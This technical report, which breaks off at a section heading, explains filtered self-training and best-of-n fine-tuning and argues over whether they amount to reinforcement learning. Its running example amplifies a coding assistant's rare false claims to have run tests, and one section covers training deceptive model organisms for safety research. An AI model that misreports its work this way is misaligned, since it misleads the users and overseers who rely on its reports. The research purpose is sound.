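# Fine-tuning a model on its own filtered outputs as a form of reinforcement learning

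## How a model is trained on its own filtered outputs

Filtered self-training changes a language model's behavior by fine-tuning it on a selection of its own outputs. A developer samples many responses from the model, discards those that fail some test, and trains the model to make the remaining responses more likely. The model must produce the desired behavior occasionally, and someone must be able to recognize it, but nobody has to write examples of it.

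Most uses aim to improve skills such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Some safety researchers instead use the method to give a model a fault they want to study. In both cases, the procedure looks much like reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts toward those with higher rewards. Here, the test result serves as the reward. Researchers disagree about how similar the two methods are, which matters for predicting how several rounds of training will change a model.

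A language model builds a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities that it computes from the text so far. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for a given prompt the model defines a probability distribution over every response it could give. The model is therefore called a policy, the RL term for a rule that assigns probabilities to the available actions. The base model is the policy before the first round of filtering, and it may already have gone through a lot of training.

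### One round, step by step

Lambert's textbook on the later stages of model training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method as among the most widely used and least documented in the area. The developer first picks a set of prompts, often reusing those from an earlier stage of training, although this carries some risk of overfitting. The model then generates n responses to each prompt, with a setting called temperature controlling how varied they are.

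The developer then filters the responses, using any rule or score that decides which ones to keep. The filter could be a program that compares an answer with the known solution, a second language model acting as judge, or a reward model, which is a network trained on human comparisons to predict which responses people prefer. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the model on the kept responses, exactly as if a person had written them. One pass through these steps is called a round. Sampling from the new model and repeating the steps is called expert iteration.

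Suppose a coding assistant falsely reports having run tests in one response out of 10,000, and a researcher wants a version that does this often. The filter is a classifier that passes only responses containing the false report. The base rate, written ε, is the probability that a single response from the base model passes the filter, so here ε = 0.0001. Collecting a thousand examples would require sampling about ten million responses. The filter determines which behavior is reinforced, and the training step is the same whether that behavior is a correct proof or a false report.

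### Two ways to harvest

Developers use two rules to choose which outputs to train on, and they give very different results when the desired behavior is rare. Best-of-n draws n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, so every prompt contributes one example even if all n responses are bad. Rejection sampling keeps every response that passes a yes-or-no test, so a prompt with no passing response contributes nothing.

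Suppose the researcher samples 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and each response has a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing the false report, whatever the prompt. About 10 of the 100,000 responses will pass the filter. Rejection sampling keeps only those 10, all of them false reports. Best-of-100 keeps one response per prompt, or 1,000 examples. The chance that a prompt has a false report among its 100 responses is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or just under 1%, so roughly 990 of the 1,000 examples do not show the behavior. With n = 10,000, the share that do would rise to 63%. The even base rate is a simplification, because real behaviors cluster on certain prompts, and rejection sampling will over-represent those prompts.

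Lambert describes a variant that falls in between, using an example with five prompts and four scored responses to each. Taking the top response per prompt gives scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the top five overall gives two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. A yes-or-no filter with a threshold between 0.6 and 0.7 would keep the same five responses, so selecting across the whole pool works like rejection sampling with a threshold that depends on the scores in the pool.

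Papers use the names for these methods inconsistently. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its chat models, uses "Rejection Sampling fine-tuning" for what this report calls best-of-n. *Marathoner* (2026) uses nearly the same phrase for training a model on the successful outputs of a different, much larger one. The large model, Kimi K3, attempted 53,000 tasks, and its 40,820 successful attempts became the smaller model's training data, so the smaller model never trained on its own outputs. Best-of-n can also be used without training, as a way of using more computation to produce a single answer.

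### What fine-tuning on the harvest does

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower this quantity, averaged over the prompts x and responses y in the harvest:

loss(θ) = −average of ln π_θ(y | x)

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to response y given prompt x. The loss is the cross-entropy between the filtered responses and the model. A response with probability 0.0001 adds 9.2 to the sum and one with probability 0.5 adds 0.7, so the loss can fall most on responses to which the model currently assigns low probability. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, the loss would reach its minimum when the model matched the distribution that produced the filtered responses. Actual training stops well short of that, after a few passes over a finite set of examples.

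How far has the model moved? The usual measure is KL divergence. For two distributions q and p over responses, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the standard definition:

KL(q‖p) = average, over responses y drawn from q, of ln [q(y) / p(y)]

The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. The value is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it depends on which one comes first. The coding assistant shows by how much. Sort its responses into two outcomes, false report or not. The base model has probabilities 0.0001 and 0.9999. Say that training brings them to 0.5 and 0.5. Then

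KL(new‖base) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.0001) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9999) ≈ 3.91 nats

KL(base‖new) = 0.0001 ln(0.0001/0.5) + 0.9999 ln(0.9999/0.5) ≈ 0.69 nats

The first number is large because half of the new model's responses are of a kind the base model almost never gives. The second is small because the new model still gives nearly all of the base model's responses, just half as often. If the new model gave a false report every time, the first number would rise to 9.21 (ln 10,000), and the second would become infinite because the new model would give zero probability to responses the base model gives constantly.

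Minimizing cross-entropy on the filtered outputs is the same as minimizing the KL divergence KL(filtered outputs‖model), because the two differ only by a constant that training doesn't change. Most reinforcement learning on language models puts the model first in the KL divergence instead.

### Reward with a penalty for drifting

Left to itself, reward maximization has a crude solution: put all probability on whichever response scores highest. Developers usually want the reward to go up while the model stays recognizably itself, so they subtract a penalty. KL-regularized reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximizes

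expected reward under π − β · KL(π‖base)

The new policy comes first in the KL term. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) explain in *RAFT* that, with this order, the penalty discourages the new model from giving much probability to responses that were improbable under the initial model, and rules out any that the initial model could not produce. Meta's team set β to 0.01 for the smaller *Llama 2* models and 0.005 for the larger ones, and found that the penalty made training more stable and reduced reward hacking, which is scoring well on a task's measure without doing what was intended.

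The objective has an exact solution. Multiply the base model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one:

π*(y | x) ∝ base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

This follows from writing the reward as β log exp(r/β) and collecting terms. The objective becomes −β · KL(π‖π*) plus a constant, so it is largest when π equals π*.

The coefficient β is the amount of reward that the policy must gain to justify one nat of divergence. When β is large, the solution hardly differs from the base model. As β approaches 0, responses with less than the top reward disappear. Suppose the false report earns a reward of 1 and every other response earns 0. At β = 1, the solution contains the false report 2.7 times in 10,000, barely a change from the base model. The rate is 1.5% at β = 0.2, 69% at β = 0.1, and over 99.99% at β = 0.05. Almost all of the change occurs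 within a narrow range of β, and the rarer the behavior, the smaller β has to be before its rate rises noticeably. The formula only shifts probability from failing responses to passing ones, and at every value of β the passing responses keep the same proportions relative to one another as in the base model.

### From board games to language models

Expert iteration was first developed for playing games. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a neural network to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The expert was a slow search through possible continuations. The network learned to imitate the expert's moves, the improved network guided a stronger search, and the cycle repeated. The resulting player beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classes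 both this method and AlphaZero's training for chess and Go as versions of approximate policy iteration, an established family of RL algorithms.

Work on language models replaced the search with sampling and filtering. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had a model with 6 billion parameters write out its reasoning on arithmetic and commonsense questions, kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and fine-tuned the model on it. On one commonsense benchmark, the fine-tuned model scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% scored by a model 30 times larger.

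Several variants followed in 2023. In April, Dong and colleagues repeated best-of-n harvesting with a reward model as the filter. In July, *Llama 2* described chat models whose first few versions relied on best-of-n fine-tuning alone, before Meta added PPO, the standard RL algorithm of the time. In August, *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) kept only machine translations that scored above a threshold, then raised the threshold in steps to train on a smaller and better set each time. In December, *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) simplified the method to a yes-or-no check on mathematics and coding problems and tested it on larger models.

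These methods differ in which model they fine-tune each round, and the choice matters over many rounds. Dong and colleagues and Gulcehre and colleagues keep training the latest model. Zelikman and colleagues and Singh and colleagues sample from the latest model but fine-tune the original one each time, so only the filtered outputs carry over from round to round.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

The method is now usually one stage among several. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a widely copied reasoning model, puts it between two stages of reinforcement learning (RL). According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the developers drew 600,000 correct reasoning samples from the model produced by the first RL stage and added about 200,000 samples of other kinds. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that they then used this data to fine-tune the original pretrained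 model rather than the RL-trained one. Filtered fine-tuning thus transfers behavior learned through RL to a fresh copy of the pretrained model. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) follows the same pattern with four samples per question and favors questions on which the samples agree. *MintAct* (2026) uses the stage to merge several models. RL produces a specialist for each kind of task, and a single model then trains on the filtered successes of all the specialists.

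Other developers stay closer to the plain version. *ActICL* (2026) trains each model on 4,000 of its own passing attempts, with the stated aim of keeping the training within behavior the model can already produce. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about weather, requires a correct answer, a recorded use of the right tool and a well-formed output. It keeps at most two attempts per question and prefers those with fewer errors and turns, so even a filter that sounds like a simple pass or fail can also select for style.

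The pass rates in *Zephyrus-R1* also show how far ordinary use is from the coding assistant. Its smaller model passed the main checks on 31.7% of roughly 5,700 attempts, and its larger one on 55.0% of about as many. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, most likely none of 5,700 attempts would pass.

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) tested how much of the benefit comes from the filter rather than the extra training by fine-tuning GLM-4.6 on its own outputs with and without filtering. The average benchmark score was 0.421 with the filter and 0.205 without, and the unfiltered version did worse than GLM-4.6 before fine-tuning. This drop is a little odd because, under idealized assumptions, a model already minimizes cross-entropy on its own unfiltered samples and has nothing to learn from them. The drop presumably comes from something those assumptions leave out, such as a small sample or a difference between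 how the developers generated the data and how they tested the model.

Not every pipeline relies on filtering. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that combines two experts by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the responses and the teachers score each token by the probability they assign to it. The report does not list filtered fine-tuning among the main stages. The September 2026 version of Lambert's textbook treats the move to this kind of distillation as a separate training recipe.

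### Why makers of model organisms use it

In AI safety, a model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave in some way so they can study the misbehavior. The obvious way to build one is to fine-tune a model on examples of the misbehavior written by the researchers or by another model. But the model then also learns the writing style of those examples, and training heavily on another model's text often damages a model's abilities. A detector that flags the resulting organism may be detecting only the unfamiliar style.

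With filtering, every training example is something the model wrote in its own words without being told to misbehave. A researcher could also get examples in the model's own words by instructing it to misbehave and then training on the responses with the instruction removed. But those responses may differ from what the model does without such an instruction.

Some evidence suggests that the source of the text matters, but findings conflict on whether a model's own text is better. A student project, *some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, reports as a preliminary finding that models became better aligned and more coherent after training on their own regenerated answers, while text from other models did harm. By contrast, *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* describes an attempt to train models to admit mistakes, in which wrong answers from outside sources worked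 better than the model's own.

Fine-tuning a model on its own responses may still change its behavior. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned model organisms on their own responses, selected by a general-purpose reward model unrelated to the misbehavior. For one type of organism, misalignment fell in 15 of 20 runs, but the average drop was only half a percentage point, and the effect varied by type.

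### Two views

On one view, filtered self-training is a simple form of reinforcement learning. The filter gives a reward of 1 or 0, and fine-tuning on the outputs that pass moves the model toward the optimal policy under the KL-regularized objective when β is very small. Several of the method's inventors describe it this way. Zelikman and colleagues describe their loop as approximating a policy gradient, the standard technique for raising expected reward in small steps, and *Llama 2* lists best-of-n fine-tuning as one of its two RL algorithms.

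The other view is that the model is imitating a filtered record of its own past outputs. Responses that fail the filter don't affect the weights. The data stops being on-policy (sampled from the current model) as soon as training begins to change the model. The KL divergence that fine-tuning minimizes also has its arguments in the opposite order from the one in the RL objective. The two views may lead to similar predictions for a model that passes the filter half the time. Their predictions could differ more for a false report that appears once in 10,000 responses, both in how fast it becomes more common and in what else in the model changes with it.

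## The case that filtering and retraining is reinforcement learning

Several arguments make this claim precise, but they do not all prove the same thing. Some compare the distribution that fine-tuning aims at with the solution of the KL-regularized objective. Others concern the training itself, either the direction of its first step or what a falling loss guarantees about the pass rate, which is the probability that a response from the current model passes the filter. Each argument has conditions, and several of these conditions become hard to meet when the behavior being selected for appears once in 10,000 responses.

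### The target of a yes-or-no filter

Rejection sampling leaves the passing responses to a prompt in their original proportions, so they follow the base distribution conditioned on passing:

filtered(y) = base(y)/ε if y passes, and 0 otherwise

Plenty of other distributions also pass every time. A model that answered every request with the same false report, word for word, would have a perfect pass rate. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that among all the distributions that always pass, the filtered one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. The proof is short. On every passing response, base(y) equals ε · filtered(y), so for any distribution q that contains only passing responses,

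KL(q‖base) = KL(q‖filtered) + ln(1/ε)

The last term is the same for every q, and the term before it is zero only when q is the filtered distribution.

Suppose nine in ten of the coding assistant's false reports claim that all tests passed, and one in ten makes up the number of tests that passed. Rejection sampling keeps that ratio, and the resulting model is 9.21 nats from the base model. A model that always gave a false report but split evenly between the two kinds would be 9.72 nats away, and one that only made up numbers would be 11.51 nats away.

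Like filtering, the KL-regularized solution preserves the relative probabilities of the passing responses. As β approaches 0, the probability of a failing response also approaches 0, so the solution converges to the filtered distribution. A developer who ran RL to completion with a tiny penalty would end up with nearly the same policy as one who fine-tuned perfectly on the filtered responses. The penalty is still necessary, because at β = 0 every distribution that always passes earns the maximum reward, and the objective doesn't favor any one of them.

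Many developers run RL without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove a theorem for this case. With a yes-or-no reward, policy gradient training converges to the always-passing policy closest in KL to the starting policy, even though the objective has no term for closeness. Their argument alternates between two operations. The first reweights the current policy by the reward, which is the filtering step. The second finds the policy closest to the result among those the model can represent, which is the fine-tuning step. The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, a convex family of policies and "suitable regularity conditions". The distributions that a neural network can represent do not generally form a convex family, so the theorem is an idealization for language models.

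Filtering is identical to conditioning without any such assumption, but ordinary practice departs from this in small ways. The "base distribution" in the formula is whatever distribution the samples came from. Singh and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt when they sampled, so they conditioned the prompted model's distribution on passing. Sampling at a temperature other than 1 has a similar effect. Many developers also discard some of the samples that pass. In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) keep a single unique solution per question in each round, which raises the share of unusual solutions relative to common ones.

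The fine-tuning must also reach its target. The theorem describes what the model would learn from unlimited filtered samples. But 100,000 samples yield only 10 false reports, which give very little information about the proportions of different false reports, let alone how those proportions vary by prompt.

### Best-of-n and its hidden penalty

Best-of-n doesn't drive the pass rate all the way to 1, so it corresponds to the regularized solution at some positive β. To find which one, take a yes-or-no filter and suppose that the developer chooses at random among tied responses. With probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, at least one of the n responses passes, and the kept response is then a random draw from the base model's passing responses. Otherwise it is a random draw from the failing ones. Best-of-n therefore changes the odds of passing and leaves the proportions within each group alone. The KL-regularized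 solution for a 0-or-1 reward does exactly the same, multiplying the odds by exp(1/β). Setting the two odds equal gives

exp(1/β) = (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) / (ε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹)

This equality is exact and doesn't depend on taking a limit, but it does require breaking ties at random. Taking the first passing response also works, because the order of the draws is random, but taking the shortest one does not.

For the false report, with ε = 0.0001 and n = 16, the right-hand side is 16.0 and β is about 0.36. Other base rates give other values:

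| Base rate ε | Pass rate under best-of-16 | exp(1/β) | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 16.0 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 17.3 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 81.5% | 39.6 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 99.998% | 65,535 | 0.09 |

When the behavior is rare, exp(1/β) is close to n, so β is close to 1/ln n. When the behavior is common, β is much smaller. Best-of-16 therefore acts like RL with a heavier penalty on prompts where the model seldom passes than on prompts where it often does.

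For each prompt taken alone, best-of-n is exactly equivalent to regularized RL. Over a whole set of prompts, the equivalent penalty β varies with the base rate, and it's not obvious that anyone would choose that pattern on purpose. An ordinary RL run uses one β for all prompts. At β = 0.36, a prompt with a base rate of one half would end at a pass rate of 94%, compared with 99.998% under best-of-16. For the false report, n = 10,000 corresponds to a β of about 0.10.

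*Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) analyzes a variant that avoids the varying penalty. In soft best-of-n, the developer draws n responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(reward/β). For bounded rewards, the result converges to the KL-regularized solution at that same β as n grows, for every prompt. The n required depends on the base rate. At β = 0.1, soft best-of-n with n = 10,000 would produce the false report about 47% of the time, compared with 69% in the exact solution. With n = 16, it would do so at most 0.16% of the time, because only that share of batches contains a false report.

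### When the filter gives scores

A reward model rarely gives two responses the same score, so ties stop mattering and a different reward takes the place of pass or fail. Let Q(y) be the quantile of a response: the probability that a random response from the base model scores no higher. For y to win, the other n − 1 draws must all score below it. With continuous scores, that gives

best-of-n(y) = n · base(y) · Q(y)ⁿ⁻¹

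Since Q(y)ⁿ⁻¹ equals exp((n − 1) · ln Q(y)), this has the form of the KL-regularized solution, with ln Q(y) as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) derives this correspondence. For n = 16, β = 0.067, which is not comparable with the 0.36 above because the rewards have different scales.

When the reward is the log of a response's quantile, moving from the 10th percentile to the 20th adds 0.69, as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th. Moving from the 99th percentile to the 99.99th adds only 0.01. Sessa and colleagues point out that this reward does more to discourage bad responses than to encourage the best ones. It also depends only on rank, so rescaling the scores without reordering them doesn't change it. They conjecture that both features make the reward harder to hack. That seems plausible for a scorer that occasionally gives absurdly high values,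 but a response that fools the scorer still ranks first and so gets the highest reward.

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) states that the best-of-n distribution is not the optimum of the KL-regularized objective. This doesn't contradict the results above, because the paper treats the raw score as the reward and assumes that no two responses share a score. A reward with only two values is a special case because any increasing transformation of it is a shift and a rescaling, and β can absorb both.

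The raw score may not be the right measure, because reward models learn from comparisons that record which response people prefer but not by how much. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) therefore looks for the policy that wins most often against the base model at a given KL divergence. That policy is the KL-regularized solution with the quantile as the reward. Best-of-n, which uses the log of the quantile instead, is a nearly optimal solution to the RL problem by this measure. Its win rate is n/(n + 1), or 94% for n = 16, which is within one percentage point of the optimum at n = 2 and closer for larger n.

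The continuous formula is an approximation for language models, because their possible responses are discrete. Sessa and colleagues also give the exact version, which replaces the n in front with a correction factor between 1 and n. The factor is close to n when each individual response is improbable, which is almost always true of long responses. A yes-or-no filter produces many ties, which push the factor well below n, so that case needs its own formula.

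### Training toward the best-of-n distribution

If best-of-n is the solution to an RL problem, a developer could train a model to match it and then draw one response instead of n. Sessa and colleagues describe a supervised method and an RL method with this same target, one for each order of the KL divergence. Minimizing KL(best-of-n‖model) means fine-tuning on best-of-n samples, which is ordinary filtered self-training. Minimizing KL(model‖best-of-n) means sampling from the model being trained and following a policy gradient, with the log quantile as the reward and a penalty, weighted by β = 1/(n − 1), for moving away from the base model.

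BOND, short for Best-of-N Distillation, minimizes a weighted average of the two divergences. It estimates each response's quantile by scoring a few base-model responses to the same prompt and counting how many score no higher. On a summarization task with n set to 4, 8 and 16, Sessa and colleagues compared an equal weighting with the pure policy gradient and pure fine-tuning versions. Equal weighting reduced both divergences and matched the policy gradient version on reward quantile, while the fine-tuning version scored lower. A variant applies the method repeatedly with a small n.

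Amini and colleagues use only the policy gradient direction, which they optimize with PPO. They show that their objective is at least

(n − 1) · expected ln F − KL(model‖base)

where F is the probability that a random base response scores strictly lower. This is the familiar trade-off between reward and KL. They tested the method by steering a small model toward positive movie reviews. In each of two comparisons, it supplied half of the points on the frontier of the best available trade-offs, while PPO on the usual objective supplied 4% in one and 33% in the other.

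Plain fine-tuning on best-of-n samples did badly in these experiments. Amini and colleagues found that it didn't reach a good trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Gui and colleagues, who call it valid in theory, saw only marginal improvement over the starting model and attributed this to inefficient use of data. Their method adds a term that contrasts the best of the n responses with the worst. The shared target is real, but the two arguments about distributions don't establish that a realistic amount of fine-tuning gets close to it. To understand progress during training, one has to look at gradients.

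### The first gradient step

With a 0-or-1 reward, expected reward is simply the pass rate. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, which gives the direction of steepest increase. The policy gradient is

∇(pass rate) = average, over responses y drawn from the model, of reward(y) · ∇ ln π(y)

Failing responses contribute zero to this average. Passing responses make up a fraction ε of the draws, so the average over all responses equals ε times the average over passing responses alone. That second average is exactly what SFT computes on the harvest before the model has changed. Hence

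first SFT step = ∇(pass rate)/ε = ∇ ln(pass rate)

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general result that the gradient of the log pass rate equals the average log-likelihood gradient over successful outputs only. The first step of fine-tuning on the filtered outputs therefore points in the same direction as the policy gradient and is 1/ε times as long, where ε is the pass rate.

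At the first step, using failed responses as negative examples would not change the expected gradient, which answers the imitation view's objection that these responses never affect the weights. RL algorithms commonly turn failures into negative examples by subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every reward. As Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) note in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, a baseline changes only the noise in the gradient, not its expected value, as long as the responses come from the current model. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SFT as a policy gradient with the baseline fixed at zero, so every kept example has a weight of 1. Its own method sets the baseline to the model's current success probability, which reduces the weight on problems the model has already mastered. For a behavior with a pass rate of 0.0001, that would change the weight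 from 1 to 0.9999.

Costello and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a less rigorous argument. They give correct answers a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1, and assume that the gradient of a wrong answer is equal and opposite to that of the right answer wherever the two differ. The policy gradient is then twice the SFT gradient on correct answers. This doubling doesn't require such a strong assumption, because replacing rewards of 0 and 1 with −1 and +1 doubles them and subtracts a constant, which exactly doubles the expected policy gradient.

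This identity holds throughout training if the algorithm samples new responses from the current model at every step. Shenfeld and colleagues tested such an algorithm, 1–0 Reinforce, which trains only on the correct answers. On science questions, with a 3-billion-parameter model, it behaved much like GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt and also learns from incorrect ones.

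### Why the logarithm matters for rare behaviors

Ordinary RL has a weak signal when successes are rare. If one prompt has a pass rate of 0.5 and another has 0.0001, a relative increase of 10% in either raises its log pass rate by the same amount, but the increase on the first prompt adds 5,000 times as much expected reward. Training on expected reward will therefore concentrate on prompts where the model already does well. Training on the log pass rate removes this imbalance by weighting each prompt by the inverse of its pass rate.

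Whether filtered self-training gets this benefit depends on how the developer combines the prompts. If every passing response goes into one pool, the easy prompt supplies 5,000 examples for each one from the hard prompt. The inverse weighting and the example counts then cancel, and the first step follows the gradient of the log of the *average* pass rate, which points in the same direction as the plain policy gradient. Tajwar and colleagues avoid this by first averaging over the successes within each prompt, so a prompt with one success counts as much as one with many.

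The overall factor of 1/ε has little effect because Costello and colleagues train with AdamW, a standard optimizer that divides each parameter's gradient by its recent size, which largely cancels a constant factor. The difference in noise remains. Nearly every response in an ordinary RL batch for the false report gets no reward, whereas every example in a filtered training batch shows the behavior.

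The sampling cost remains, whatever the training rule. Tajwar and colleagues make the dependence on sampling explicit with a series expansion:

ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Here p is the pass rate on one prompt, and (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k responses all fail. Ordinary RL follows the gradient of the first term only. A developer who draws n responses per prompt, averages over the successes and skips the prompt if there are none is following, on average, the gradient of the first n terms. Adding up those terms shows that the weight on the prompt, relative to ordinary RL, is

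(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p

For the false report, the extra weight is 16 when n = 16 and about 6,300 when n = 10,000, compared with 10,000 for the full logarithm. It can never exceed the number of responses drawn. At n = 16, more than 99.8% of prompts would contribute nothing in a given pass.

The first update when fine-tuning on best-of-n samples is almost the same as in reinforcement learning, even though the samples include many failing responses. The failing responses are a random selection of what the model already writes, so on average they change it little. With n = 16, the weight on this update is about 15.

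Tajwar and colleagues tested the effect in a setting where they could compute the log pass rate exactly. They trained an image classifier on ImageNet, rewarding each guess with 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 categories, an untrained network is right roughly once in 1,000 guesses. Ordinary policy gradient training made no meaningful progress, even with 1,024 guesses per image. Their method, using the same sparse successes, closely tracked exact maximum-likelihood training once it had enough guesses. This is good evidence that the logarithm helps at low pass rates. However, 1,024 guesses still produce about one success per image at the start, so the classifier is in a far better position than the coding assistant with 16 samples per prompt.

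### Why the examples must come from the model

The gradient argument relies on the model having generated its own training data. *GFT* (2026) analyzes fine-tuning on an expert's demonstrations instead. This is still formally a policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly, but each example now has a weight of 1/π(y), the inverse of the probability that the model assigns to the whole response. The weight is extremely large for long texts, and largest for those the model is least likely to produce. *GFT* calls this a degenerate form of RL with an extremely sparse reward and high variance.

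Self-generated data avoids this problem, at least at first. The model produces each passing response in proportion to its probability, which cancels the inverse weight and leaves all passing responses with the same factor, 1/ε. Filtered self-training is therefore much closer to RL than supervised fine-tuning in general.

A model's own data doesn't always teach it more than data from other sources. Costello and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on 2,000 solutions to school mathematics problems from each of three sources. Its accuracy rose from 41.9% to 52.5% with its own correct solutions, to only 45.5% with human-written ones, and to 54.0% with solutions from a 9-billion-parameter model. The comparison with human solutions fits the weighting argument, but the result for the larger model suggests that other factors, such as solution quality, can outweigh it.

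The cancellation holds only for the first step. Once training changes the model, the filtered outputs come from an older distribution, and the effective weight on a passing response becomes base(y)/(ε · π(y)). A response whose probability has doubled then has half its original weight. The gradient argument therefore doesn't cover the rest of the round, which needs a different argument.

### A lower bound on the pass rate

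Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, supply one that holds throughout training. Let u(y) = π(y)/base(y), the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response. The model's pass rate is then ε times the average of u over the filtered responses. Every positive number satisfies u ≥ 1 + ln u, so

pass rate ≥ ε · (1 + average of ln u over the filtered responses)

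Since ln u is ln π(y) minus a quantity that training does not affect, raising the right-hand side is the same as lowering the SFT loss. Supervised fine-tuning on the filtered outputs therefore maximizes a lower bound on expected reward. The derivation belongs to reward-weighted regression, an older family of RL methods that researchers first used for robots.

Before training, u is 1 for every response and both sides equal ε. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) shows that any policy that raises the bound above its starting value must also have a higher expected reward than the model that supplied the data. So if SFT on a large enough set of filtered outputs improves the loss, the pass rate can't end up lower than it was at the start.

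The bound is exact only at u = 1, and it loosens as training changes the model. Suppose that training multiplies the probability of every false report by the same factor. If the true pass rate doubles from 0.01% to 0.02%, the bound guarantees 0.017%. If the true rate reaches 50%, the bound guarantees only 0.095%, and at 100% it guarantees 0.10%. For a behavior that starts at 50%, the bound guarantees 85% when the true rate reaches 100%. The bound is therefore informative for a skill that the model already shows half the time, but it guarantees very little for one that the model almost never shows.

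Qin and Springenberg respond by tightening the bound. Their variant reweights the training examples as the model moves away from the policy that supplied them. It beat standard SFT on the same data, scoring 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, analyze a method that weights each example by the model's current probability for it. They prove that this gives a tighter bound than SFT, but find that it also lets the model drift. With 10,000 training examples, the method raised average scores on mathematics tests by 15.2 points, compared with 4.1 for SFT, but lowered medical test scores by 2.2 points. Adding a KL penalty toward the base model turned the medical result into a gain of 10.7 points. Both papers concern curated data in general, so they test the bound rather than self-training.

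### The expectation-maximization reading

Singh and colleagues derive the same training procedure from a bound on the *logarithm* of the pass rate, which is the better bound for rare behaviors. They treat success as an observed event and the response that led to it as a hidden variable. They then apply expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method for problems with hidden variables, which alternates between two steps. The E-step works out which responses probably produced the success, given the current model. With a yes-or-no reward, this gives the filtered distribution. The M-step fits the model to those responses, which is supervised fine-tuning. They named their method ReST-EM after expectation-maximization and credit the underlying idea to 1997 work by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton.

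For a yes-or-no filter, their bound simplifies to

pass rate ≥ exp(−KL(filtered‖model))

The KL divergence is the amount by which the SFT loss exceeds its minimum. Before training, it is ln(1/ε), or 9.21 nats for the false report, and the bound equals the base rate of 0.0001. If training reduces the excess loss to 1 nat, the pass rate is at least 37%. In the example where the probability of every false report rises by the same factor, this bound is exact at every pass rate up to 100%, while the bound from u ≥ 1 + ln u never exceeds 0.10%.

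The bound becomes loose when training raises the probability of some passing responses much more than others. A model that always claimed that all tests had passed, and never invented a number, would have a pass rate of 100%, but its KL divergence from the filtered distribution would be infinite, so the bound would guarantee nothing. The bound also applies to whole responses, so for a response of 500 tokens, an excess loss of 1 nat requires the model to be within 0.002 nats per token of a perfect fit. It must fit new filtered responses this closely, not just the ones in the training set. A model trained on ten examples can memorize them without coming close to that fit on new ones.

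Repeating the two steps never lowers the bound, provided that each M-step improves on the current model's fit. Singh and colleagues identify the timing of sampling as a key difference between their procedure and standard RL. Standard RL updates the policy continuously and collects new data from the latest version, while ReST-EM draws a whole dataset from the previous round's policy and holds it fixed during fine-tuning. They regard this as an advantage because separating sampling from training makes both easier to run on large models. However, Le Roux and colleagues observe that training only on successes keeps the model close to the distribution that produced them, which limits how much it can improve before the developer has to sample again.

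## The case that it differs from reinforcement learning

A filter chooses among whole responses that the base model has already written, so features that usually occur together in those responses also occur together in the selection. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters and could strengthen one feature without the others. If nine in ten of the coding assistant's false reports follow a crashed test command, about nine in ten of the false reports that pass the filter will too. A model that learned through RL to give false reports might give them whether or not anything had crashed.

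People who make this argument for distinguishing the two methods think filtering is safer. Another, independent argument is that filtered self-training tends to improve a model less than RL does.

### Filtering as conditioning

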